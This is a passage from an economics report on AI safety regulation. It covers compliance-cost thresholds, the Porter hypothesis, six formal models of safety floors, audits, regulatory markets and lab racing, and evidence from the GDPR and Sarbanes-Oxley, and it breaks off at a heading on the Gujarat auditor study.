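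The exemption shifts the advantage to the small firm, since its large competitor now pays for an audit and it doesn't. The heaviest burden then falls on companies that have just outgrown the exemption. Suppose a firm keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. It earns $100 million on revenue of $500 million, but if its revenue rises slightly, it loses the exemption and its profit drops to $95 million. Its revenue has to reach $525 million for it to be as well off as before. A firm expecting revenue of $510 million would earn more by holding it at $500 million.

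A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in less than four weeks, so the threshold will barely slow it down. A company growing by 2 percent a year would take more than two years to do so and might well decide to stay small. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

Ball warns that as more developers pass thresholds based on computing power, the rules will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate companies than individual models. An exemption based on a company's revenue avoids this problem, but it also exempts a small company that trains a dangerous model, even though such a company could least afford to compensate its victims.

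### Rules that might pay for themselves

The calculations so far treat compliance as a pure cost to the firm, but under the Porter hypothesis, a rule can also save it money. Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, proposed the hypothesis in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. They wrote that companies overlook ways to save money and that a well-designed pollution rule makes managers look for them. An AI developer required to record what its agent does might learn why the agent fails at ordinary tasks, and fixing those failures could bring in more money than the records cost.

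Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same year that companies don't usually need a law to make them do something profitable. Porter's defenders can answer that managers have limited time, or that competitors copy innovations, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them.

In 1997, Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer distinguished a weak version of the Porter hypothesis, in which rules prompt innovation, from a strong version, in which that innovation more than covers the firm's cost of complying. They found that after compliance costs rose in an American industry, the industry spent more on research but did not apply for noticeably more patents.

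Later reviews have found more support for the weak version. Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and Lanoie (2013), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, judged the evidence for it fairly clear and the evidence for the strong version mixed. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, concluded that rules encourage cleaner technology, but that the gains from it don't cover the regulated companies' costs. Cohen and Tubb (2018) combined the results of 103 studies and found no statistically significant effect in most estimates. Positive effects were more common for whole regions and countries than for individual firms, which could mean that the benefits go to others.

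All of this evidence concerns pollution, which a company can measure and try to reduce. A duty to write a risk framework gives engineers much less to work on. If the hypothesis holds for AI at all, it probably holds best for rules that set a required result, such as a limit on how often testers can defeat a safeguard, and let the developer choose the method.

### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree about things that outsiders can check:

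- If harm to strangers justifies the rule, required tests should find dangers that customers never asked about, and developers should have been doing too little of this testing before the law.
- If buyers can't judge safety, they should pay more for certified systems, and careful developers should seek certificates before any law requires them.
- If firms couldn't pay for the harm they cause, those with few assets should take more risks and carry little insurance.
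- If rivalry is the problem, developers should shorten their tests when a competitor is about to release a model, and they should support a rule only if it binds their closest rivals.
- If Stigler is right, the industry should have asked for the rule, and fewer new firms should enter after it passes.
- Peltzman's theory predicts compromises in which each side gets something, and the terms should shift when public opinion does.
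- Yandle would expect campaigners and companies to back the same bill for different reasons, and the companies to resist a cheaper rule that protected the public equally well.
- On Salop and Scheffman's account, prices should rise while small rivals shrink, and incumbents should oppose exemptions for those rivals.
- If Porter is right, regulated firms should develop new methods and eventually do better than similar firms that the rule doesn't cover.

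Large developers' support for a safety rule is weak evidence of their motives, so the details of what they support matter more. A developer that fears a race wants the rule to cover anyone with a comparably powerful model, but unlike a developer that hopes to raise its rivals' costs, it has no reason to want audits of a startup whose model is years behind.

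## Formal models of AI safety rules

Economists can turn theories like these into equations. To build a formal model, they specify the players, what each of them wants and who moves first, then work out how each player would respond to the others. If the algebra is right, anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an assumption. But the algebra can't show that the assumptions hold. For example, a model that assumes audits always find what they look for will make audits look good even if real auditors miss problems.

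Six recent models cover AI developers and the policies that might bind them. None of the main results comes from fitting equations to market data. Some of the models use round numbers chosen for illustration, and one takes its main risk figures from a forecasting group's scenario. The models are therefore better at showing how a rule could go wrong than how often it will.

### A weak floor can lower safety

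In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that trains a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, perhaps into a tool for hospitals. The regulator moves first and may set a minimum level of safety for either company or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer builds in some safety, and the specialist adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement in safety costs more than the last.

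Call the safety of the finished product S and the developer's part of it g. The profits are:

Developer: δrS − c₀g²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rS − c₁(S − g)²

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, r is the revenue from each point of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ are all $100 million and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 points at a cost of $6.25 million. The product scores 0.50 and brings in $50 million, so each company makes a profit of $18.75 million.

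Now suppose the law requires the specialist's finished product, which already scores 0.50, to score at least 0.40. The developer can stop working on safety. The specialist then has to add all 0.40 points, at a cost of $16 million, but it still makes $4 million, so it stays in business. The developer spends nothing and makes $20 million instead of $18.75 million. The law has reduced the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

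| Floor for the specialist | Floor for the developer | Safety of the product | Developer's profit ($ million) | Specialist's profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 20.00 | 4.00 |
| 1.00 | None | 1.00 | 41.42 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe. A lower one changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. A strict floor on the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes the whole gain. The example fixes the split, but the paper also lets the companies bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist lowers safety for every split except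 one in which a single company takes everything. They found the same effect by computer when the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

In the last row of the table, both companies are better off than with no law, and the product is twice as safe. A promise wouldn't be enough to secure this outcome, because if the developer had already added 0.50 points, the specialist would add only 0.25 and make $31.25 million, and the developer's profit would fall to $12.5 million. Laufer and colleagues suggest that some companies may call for regulation to hold each other to such a deal, which is a more innocent motive than raising rivals' costs.

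*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that safety rules do not backfire. In its model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the damage, not the provider.

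Agencies buy some safety without any law. Unless the provider has already done more, they bring the model up to the level

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b measures how costly accidents are, A how much an agency's profit depends on its costs, λ the price of training data, and β how quickly accidents fall as training data increases. If β is 1, fines that quadruple the cost of accidents double the safety level.

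Competition leads the agencies to buy more safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from rivals. The provider may buy too little, because its training helps every agency but it recovers only part of the benefit through fees.

The two models disagree because they assume different responses from the downstream company when the upstream company does less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds 0.25 points whatever the developer has done, so without a law nobody makes up for a developer that does less. A floor forces the specialist to fill the gap, so the developer does less. In Tsoy's model, the agencies already fill the gap up to k because accidents cost them money, so a floor below k gives the provider no new reason to do less, and a floor above k raises safety. Whether weak floors backfire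 in practice depends on whether downstream companies, such as one that builds hospital software, would fix a poor model without being required to.

In Tsoy's model, strict floors can also drive a provider out of the market. Suppose a chatbot saves an agency $1 million a year, the remaining accidents cost the agency $100,000, and the law requires the agency to spend $950,000 on safety training. The agency would be better off without the chatbot, even if the provider gave it away. If too many agencies are in that position, the provider can't recover its costs and leaves the market. Subsidies for safety training would raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers would have to pay for them.

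Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The main welfare measure also omits the harm that accidents do to consumers. So a safety floor that is too strict for a travel chatbot could be far too lax for a model that can help make a pathogen.

The state laws bind the company that trains the model, so backfiring is a bigger concern for proposals to regulate only the uses of AI.

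### Who keeps the money

A policy can also move profits between the companies in a supply chain. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) studies competition policy and subsidies for computing power. It doesn't model safety mandates, but its results are relevant to rules that help customers compare products.

In their model, a provider sets two prices, one for adapting its AI model to a firm's data and one for running it. Two rival firms, such as makers of legal assistants, decide how much data to train on, and more training makes their products better. The firms then set their own prices, and consumers choose between the products. The researchers judge each policy mainly by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

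A government can sharpen competition over quality, for example by punishing exaggerated claims about AI products. Each of the two firms then trains on more data and, for any given prices from the provider, charges more for the better product. Consumers always benefit. The provider also earns more, partly because it can raise its price for training, while the firms earn less.

Stronger price competition has less reliable effects. Firms that charge less have less to gain from improving their products, so they train on less data. Consumers benefit from the competition only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Computing subsidies benefit them only when those costs are low. Either policy can leave consumers, the provider and both firms better off.

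A duty to publish comparable safety results would probably work like a policy that promotes competition on quality, if customers cared about safety. In that case, it would be good for customers and the large provider but bad for the smaller companies that build on its model. This result depends on both smaller companies using the same provider. If several providers competed for their business, the price of training might not rise.

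### Satisfying the measure instead of its purpose

Laufer et al. and Tsoy both assume that officials can see how safe a product is. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a vendor chooses how open its AI system is to inspection and, separately, how much to reduce the harm it does. A customer then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. The regulator can punish the vendor for harm only if evidence turns up, which is more likely when the system is open or the customer is monitoring it. Customers won't buy a system without a minimum level of openness, which could take the form of a certificate or a set of documents.

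The vendor meets that minimum exactly, because further openness would cost money, win no sales and give the regulator evidence to use against it. It reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties justify. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, because the paperwork is in order but the vendor has done less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

The problem is worse when changing vendors is expensive. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains little from evidence of harm, so it monitors the vendor less, and the vendor has less to fear.

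In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, the system has a 60 percent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing, and society would be best off if the vendor eliminated the risk. When changing vendors is very costly, the vendor reduces that chance to only 37 percent. Making it easier to switch brings it down to 27 percent. Adding a strong right to independent audits brings it to zero.

The paper's equations show that an audit 42 percent as strong as the one in the example would have eliminated the harm without any change in switching costs. Raising the minimum for openness from the example's 0.2 to about 0.92, on a scale from 0 to 1, would also have eliminated it. Documentation can therefore work in this model, but only if it exposes enough for a regulator to act on.

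Burnat and Davidson find that independent audits are the strongest single remedy, but the model leaves out the cost of an audit, such as the $100 million bill in the earlier example. A legislator therefore can't use the model to judge whether an audit is worth its price. Burnat and Davidson also accept that a ceremonial audit, or one that the vendor controls, would add little.

### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

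An auditor's vigilance may depend on what it gets paid for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study this in a regulatory market, an idea they credit to Clark and Hadfield (2019). The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every AI company must buy oversight from one of them. Competition is supposed to push the regulators to invent better tests. The regulators might also have powers that auditors usually lack, such as imposing fines. Ball's scheme of private certifiers is similar, except that developers would choose whether to join.

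In the model, a regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies see its decision before choosing whether to develop their systems safely. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win a large prize for reaching the market first, but it risks a disaster. If the regulator catches the company, the company has to slow down. The simulation has 50 regulators and 50 companies, which copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

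The government might offer a bounty for every unsafe company that a regulator catches. Suppose good tests cost a regulator $1 million, a regulator without them never catches anyone, and the bounty is $3 million. Companies that face good tests behave safely, so a regulator that paid for the tests catches nobody and loses $1 million, while a regulator that skips the tests breaks even. Regulators therefore stop buying good tests, and companies go back to neglecting safety.

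The government could also pay each regulator $3 million unless it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. A careful regulator that catches nobody because it deterred the companies would still make $2 million, while a careless one would lose its payment. Bova and colleagues recommend these payments, which they call vigilant incentives. The payments only work if the government can find out what regulators missed, so a regulatory market still needs capable officials.

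Larger payments deter more reckless behaviour, but they also slow companies down when the risk is low. Bova and colleagues recommend modest payments unless an accident would do great harm to outsiders. They also find that when nobody knows how large the risks are, a regulatory market balances these effects better than a government that regulates companies directly.

These results depend on companies being able to see how good a regulator is before they decide how to behave. If they can't, a good regulator still catches violations but deters fewer of them. The game also assigns companies to regulators, so it can't show what happens when companies shop around for a lenient one. In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor. The law bans tying the auditor's fee to the result, which rules out bounties but also means an auditor earns the same fee whether it finds a danger or misses it.

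### Audits compared with a limit on speed

Even a vigilant auditor might not stop developers from racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that reaches that level earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

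Slowing down makes a lab safer, because it has more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the danger falls by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the cost of waiting a month for the money, κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to earn. (Gan adds up the danger over time as a hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small.) With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the total is about 8.3 percent. The three labs acting together would accept the delay for 0.25 percent. Some of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. Most of it arises because each lab hopes to take the prize from the others.

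| Policy | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule slows every lab | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan uses the second row to estimate what the audits in the White House accord could achieve if they led labs to do much more safety work. The risk falls, but the labs offset part of the reduction by racing harder. The same reasoning applies to a statute that copied the accord, or to any audit mandate that leaves labs free to choose their speed. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

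The common rule lengthens the period from 18 months to 69. Capability research nearly stops, receiving 0.06 percent of computing power, and the labs' payoffs leave out patients and other customers who would wait four more years for better systems. Gan states that the rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, not society's.

The 75 percent probability comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, so it still helps, but by much less.

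The result depends more on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates with time. In the model, at the starting rate, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so even a lab that has nearly stopped keeps getting safer. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only prolong the danger, so racing labs would not choose to slow down and a common rule would not require it.

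Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. This gives some support to the idea, considered by Vipra and Korinek, that one responsible monopolist might be safer than a race. Gan's model has another way to slow the labs without reducing their number. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about improving capabilities, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, publication would be slower and less complete, and foreign rivals would read it too.

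### The models side by side

| Model | Who gains | Who loses | Is stricter better? | Do large and small firms differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Both companies if suitable floors bind both; the developer if a floor binds only the specialist | The specialist, if the floor binds it alone | Not always: a weak floor on the specialist can be worse than none | They differ in role, not size |
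| Tsoy | The industry, under some moderate floors | The provider and its customers, under a strict floor | Safety rises until companies stop using the model | No, the competing firms are alike |
| Qian and colleagues (quality competition) | Consumers and the provider | The firms that adapt the model | Consumers always gain from more quality competition | They differ in role, not size |
| Burnat and Davidson | People the system might harm | The vendor | Yes, up to the best level of harm reduction, but audits cost nothing | There is only one vendor |
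| Bova and colleagues | Careful companies and regulators, under vigilant incentives | Reckless companies | Only where the risk is high | No |
| Gan | All the labs, under a common rule | Customers who wait longer, whom the payoffs omit | A limit on speed does far more than audits | No, the labs are alike |

None of the six models includes lobbying. The rule always comes from outside the model, although Laufer and colleagues point out that the companies in their model would want one. None of the models lets a new developer decide whether to enter the market and challenge an established one. Tsoy's provider can leave the market, and Gan changes the number of labs by hand. Tsoy mentions separate 2025 work by Jagadeesan and colleagues on entry into the language model market.

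The models also leave out fixed compliance costs, such as a set audit fee, and none has a large and a small company doing the same job. They therefore can't be used to test whether the $5 million duty from the previous section would protect incumbents. If such a duty kept a fourth lab out of Gan's race, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 81 to 75 percent, and customers would have one fewer supplier to choose from. Gan's payoffs would include the lower risk but not the customers' loss.

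## Earlier mandates as natural experiments

Older laws have imposed the fixed compliance costs that the formal models leave out, on companies of every size. Economists study these laws as natural experiments, comparing companies that a law affects with those it doesn't, or comparing the periods before and after a known start date.

Suppose a new rule covers only companies with more than 100 employees. Over the next year, paperwork costs rise from $10 to $13 per $1,000 of sales at those companies and from $10 to $11 at smaller ones. If costs in both groups would have risen equally without the rule, the rule accounts for $2 of the $3 increase. That estimate is wrong if something else changed costs in only one group that year, or if the smaller companies copied the larger ones and so no longer showed what happens without the rule.

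Even a sound comparison covers only what researchers can count, such as fees, profits and market shares. Accidents that a law prevented leave no record. Researchers therefore know much more about what these laws cost and how they changed markets than about whether the benefits to society exceeded the costs.

### Websites under the EU's privacy law

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, in April 2016, and regulators could enforce it from 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. They must also keep records of how they use it, delete it on request and report breaches. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The recording and reporting duties resemble those in the AI laws.

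Unlike the state AI laws, the GDPR applies to firms of any size. Jiménez Hernández, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, says it affects more than 20 million firms. Because it covers firms anywhere in the world that target people in the EU, researchers have few unaffected firms to use for comparison. This causes much of the disagreement about its effects.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, visitor statistics and hosting. A browser contacts these vendors when it opens a web page, so software can list them. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular sites while posing as a visitor from France, once just before the deadline and 13 times over the following six months.

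Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its number of vendors by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's and then dropped one, 98.9 percent kept Google's.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the results. A market with ten equal firms scores 1,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score for all vendors rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171, and the score for advertising vendors rose 25 percent, from 348 to 436. Without Google and Facebook, concentration fell 6 percent, so those two companies account for the increase. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the journal version of the study, reports the same 15 and 17 percent figures.

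Concentration rose by 19.8 percent on sites that had a consent tool and by 16.5 percent on sites that did not, so people's greater readiness to consent to names they know does not seem to fully explain why large vendors did well. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites kept the large vendors because they offered a better product or looked like a smaller legal risk.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their starting levels, though advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. Sites may have relaxed their compliance because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Or vendor use may have been growing anyway, as it had by 6 percent in the year before the deadline, and would have ended 2018 higher without the law. The study has no control group, so it can't separate the two explanations. Johnson and colleagues put most weight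 on the first week, when other trends had the least time to affect the results.

The study measures concentration but has no data on prices, so it doesn't show that Google used its larger share to charge more. It also doesn't estimate the value of people being tracked by fewer companies. It identifies one clear group of winners, the sellers of privacy compliance tools. Sites' use of these tools more than doubled by the end of the year, although few sites used them.

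### Apps that vanished and apps that never appeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

Most of the apps that disappeared probably had few users, so the apps that were never launched matter more. Nobody can reliably predict which new app will succeed, so if developers launch half as many, they may also produce about half as many hits. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number launched. Janßen and colleagues put these figures into a model of how people choose apps and estimated that users would lose 32 percent of their consumer surplus in the long run.

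Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing copies and apps that lacked a privacy policy. More than a month before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters.

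This objection seriously weakens the claim that the law drove out a third of all apps. The evidence for a fall in new apps is stronger, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clear-out can't explain. Launches began to fall on both stores before May 2018, either because developers saw the law coming or because the market was running out of room for new apps.

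Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers about the law. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already developed. The survey missed developers who had already given up, so it may understate the effect. The answers suggest that the law had a real effect, though probably a smaller one than the headline figures imply.

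The study measures the law's costs to users and developers. Apps also asked for less sensitive information after the law, partly continuing an earlier trend, but the 32 percent loss does not include any benefit from this change.

### Production costs and profits

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, had a better comparison group. They used a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data each customer stores and how much computing it uses. They compared firms that operated only within the EU with firms in the same industries that operated only within the United States. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data than the American ones and using 15 percent less computing.

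Storing less data isn't a cost in itself, so the study estimated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the drop. The average increase was 22 percent. Part of that is a transfer, because it includes the risk of fines as well as security and record-keeping.

| Industry | Increase in the cost of data | Increase in variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
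| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The figures in the last column are small because data makes up a small share of firms' costs. Computing accounts for 77 percent of the combined cost of data and computing, and both are small compared with wages and equipment. A software firm with €10 million in variable costs would pay about €62,000 more a year. Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase totals €18.1 billion a year.

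Larger firms had smaller increases in the cost of data, as the theory of fixed costs would predict. But the estimates exclude multinational companies and also fixed costs, such as setting up a compliance department, which are the costs most likely to favour incumbents. The surveys that Demirer and colleagues cite put the cost of compliance at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones, which is about 40 times as much for firms that may be hundreds of times bigger.

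Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, looked at profits instead. They followed 276,638 companies with patents in 31 countries, excluding EU companies so that Europe's economic swings would not distort the results. They treated companies as more exposed to the GDPR if their industry sold more of its output directly to EU consumers. After 2018, profits at the more exposed technology companies fell by 2.1 percent, but their sales did not fall. This suggests that the law harmed them by raising their expenses, not by driving away customers.

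The loss faded about a year after enforcement began, which suggests a one-off adjustment cost. Frey and Presidente also found that smaller companies bore most of the burden, even though the database has too few small firms to be representative. They found no effect on mining companies or non-digital manufacturers, which rarely handle consumers' data. But they don't claim to have proved that the law caused the losses, because exposure to EU consumers might be correlated with something else that changed.

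Amazon, which has an interest in lighter rules, still quotes larger average falls of 8 percent in profits and 2 percent in sales. Those were Frey and Presidente's estimates before they revised their study for publication.

The law also seems to have prompted some invention. Companies applied for more patents in related technologies, which fits the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) makes a stronger claim, that good rules often speed up innovation and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The GDPR is a poor example of this, because profits fell, and Johnson and colleagues cite research in which venture capital investment in EU technology firms also fell after the law.

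### What the privacy law achieved

All four GDPR studies measure costs or concentration. None puts a value on privacy, as both Demirer and colleagues and Frey and Presidente acknowledge. The evidence of benefits is indirect. Firms that store 26 percent less data have less for thieves to steal, and apps that ask for less information collect less about their users. Such benefits can appear as costs in a study, because researchers often measure harm to business by how much less data firms collect.

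Some of the protection was weak. Many websites let trackers run before visitors had agreed, which the law doesn't allow, and many made tracking easier to accept than to refuse. This is close to what Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance, because the pop-up satisfied a visible requirement while the tracking often continued.

Reports of data breaches are even harder to interpret. European authorities received 121,165 in the year from January 2020, 19 percent more than the year before. The increase could mean that thieves stole more data or that companies hid fewer thefts. Officials will have the same problem when they start counting AI incidents.

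The EU has about 450 million residents, so €18.1 billion a year comes to about €40 each. If people value their extra privacy at more than that on average, the benefit exceeds this part of the GDPR's cost. The break-even value is higher if the losses from missing apps and the fixed costs of compliance are large. Economists have found it difficult to measure what people would pay for privacy, so the studies can't settle whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

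### Audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a closer precedent for the Illinois audits. Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report every year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. An outside auditor paid by the company must also give its own opinion. Companies with at least $75 million in publicly traded shares had to comply from late 2004. Smaller ones got repeated delays, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's opinion.

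Peter Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line as a natural experiment. A company worth $80 million is much like one worth $70 million, so if their audit bills diverge, the rule is the likely reason. Some companies kept their value below the line to avoid the duty, which would have biased the comparison, so Iliev sorted companies by their value in 2002, before regulators had set the line.

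The companies that had to comply paid much higher audit fees. They also reported their earnings more cautiously, which suggests that the rule curbed exaggeration. On balance, though, compliance lowered the market value of small companies.

Iliev's study comes closer to measuring value than the GDPR studies do, because the act mainly protects shareholders, and a share price reflects both what they pay for the audit and what they expect to gain from better accounts. A fall in price is fair evidence that the audit wasn't worth its cost to the owners of a small company. The share price doesn't capture gains to outsiders, such as investors who trust the whole market more because fraud is rarer. The result also applies only to companies near the size cutoff, so it can't show whether the audits were worthwhile at a company as large as ExxonMobil.

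Share prices would reflect almost none of the benefit of AI audits, because most of the people an audit might protect own no shares in the developer. The developer's share price could fall after a law that saves thousands of lives.

The exemption also had a drawback. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found in 2009 that some companies stayed under the $75 million line by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. The arithmetic for a $500 million revenue threshold predicts the same behaviour, and the companies that behaved this way were mostly growing slowly or not at all.

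John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the act in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that its direct costs were substantial and fell disproportionately on smaller companies, but came down over time. One reason was that in 2007 regulators replaced the original auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest controls. The early costs of AI audits may therefore overstate later ones, if regulators are willing to cut tests that find nothing.

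Coates and Srinivasan were less sure of the benefits. Financial reporting seemed to improve after 2002, but researchers had only weak evidence that the act was responsible. They also could not establish whether it discouraged companies from taking risks or from listing on American stock exchanges. The review found the research on the act's net social value inconclusive. Researchers had studied the act for a decade, with thousands of covered companies, published accounts and a sharp size threshold to work with, so a quick verdict on SB 315 seems unlikely.

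### The companies in the middle

Small firms don't always bear the heaviest compliance burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, 2022) estimates how much American employers spent on staff who did compliance work between 2002 and 2014. It combines records of the jobs at each workplace with descriptions of the tasks in each job. Almost all of an environmental inspector's work counts as compliance, for example, but almost none of a cook's does.

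Compliance took 1.34 percent of the average firm's wage bill. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. If every rule were a fixed cost, the share would fall steadily as firms grew, as in the earlier example of a $5 million audit with no exemption. The share probably peaks in the middle because small firms escape many rules, through exemptions or because officials seldom check on them, while large firms spread the cost over more workers. Mid-sized firms have outgrown the exemptions but can't yet spread the cost as widely.

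This study measures only staff costs, so it doesn't show whether a rule saved lives or just produced paperwork. It also isn't a natural experiment, because it compares firms of different sizes under all American rules at once. But it is a reason not to treat small firms and incumbents' rivals as the same group, since the rivals that worry an incumbent most are often mid-sized.

### How far the evidence reaches AI

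For frontier developers, the GDPR's effect on small firms is a weak precedent, because the state AI laws exempt small developers from the heaviest duties. The Sarbanes-Oxley and wage-bill studies are better precedents. They suggest that the laws would most affect developers that have recently crossed the $500 million revenue line, although even for them the audit in the earlier example would cost only 1 percent of revenue.

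Frontier developers also spend their money differently from the companies in the older studies. Demirer and colleagues found that a large increase in the price of a small input barely changes total costs. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year, including $700 million on computing and $20 million on safety testing and documentation. A law that doubled safety spending would raise total costs by 2 percent. If the law also left the computers idle for a month, it would waste another $58 million, nearly three times the increase in safety spending. The older studies are therefore somewhat reassuring about paperwork and audits. They provide little evidence about rules that delay releases or limit computing, such as the common speed limit in Gan's model, because none of the earlier laws restricted a company's largest input.

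AI safety mandates may also be weakly enforced. Websites cut vendors within days of a deadline backed by fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue, then appear to have gradually added them back when regulators fined nobody. Illinois's fines are far smaller. Developers have other reasons to comply, including their reputations, but outsiders should check their compliance in the second year as well as the first.

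These effects will be hard to measure because the laws cover so few companies. Iliev could compare many companies on either side of the cutoff he studied. If only two or three AI developers have revenue near $500 million, one failed product would obscure the law's effect. The laws also cover all the leading developers, so there is no similar uncovered group to compare them with.

The older evidence applies much better to organisations that use AI systems or build products on someone else's model. Like the firms under the GDPR, they are numerous and often small. A startup that builds a tutoring app on an existing model resembles the Play Store developers in that launching is cheap and nobody knows in advance which product will succeed. If launching such an app costs $100,000 and the law adds $50,000 of paperwork, some founders won't launch, and a few of the missing apps would have been popular.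 The size of the effect is uncertain because the app study has the weakest causal evidence of the four. A law that exempted these firms, or let them rely on the model developer's documents, would avoid most of the problem.

Duties on users can also help the largest developers indirectly. The GDPR put duties on websites, and they responded by dropping small vendors and keeping Google. A hospital that has to document the risks of its AI system might likewise choose a well-known supplier with an audit report it can put on file. Exempting small developers from audits wouldn't protect them from this and might hurt them, because they would have no report to show. Buyers' preference for well-known suppliers is a more plausible way for AI safety rules to increase concentration than the cost of audits. An inexpensive, voluntary certificate for small developers would weaken this effect.

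Johnson and colleagues could measure the change in the website study because they had scanned their sites in the two days before the deadline. Finding out whether Illinois's audits push customers towards the largest developers would similarly require a record, made before the audits begin, of which AI suppliers hospitals, schools and small businesses use.

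## Experiments and studies on paid auditors

An audit prevents harm only if the auditor looks carefully and reports what it finds. Studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act can rarely test this, because researchers don't get to inspect a company's books again after the audit. Pollution audits are easier to check. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent technicians to factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to repeat the auditor's readings in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.

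### The audit experiment in Gujarat

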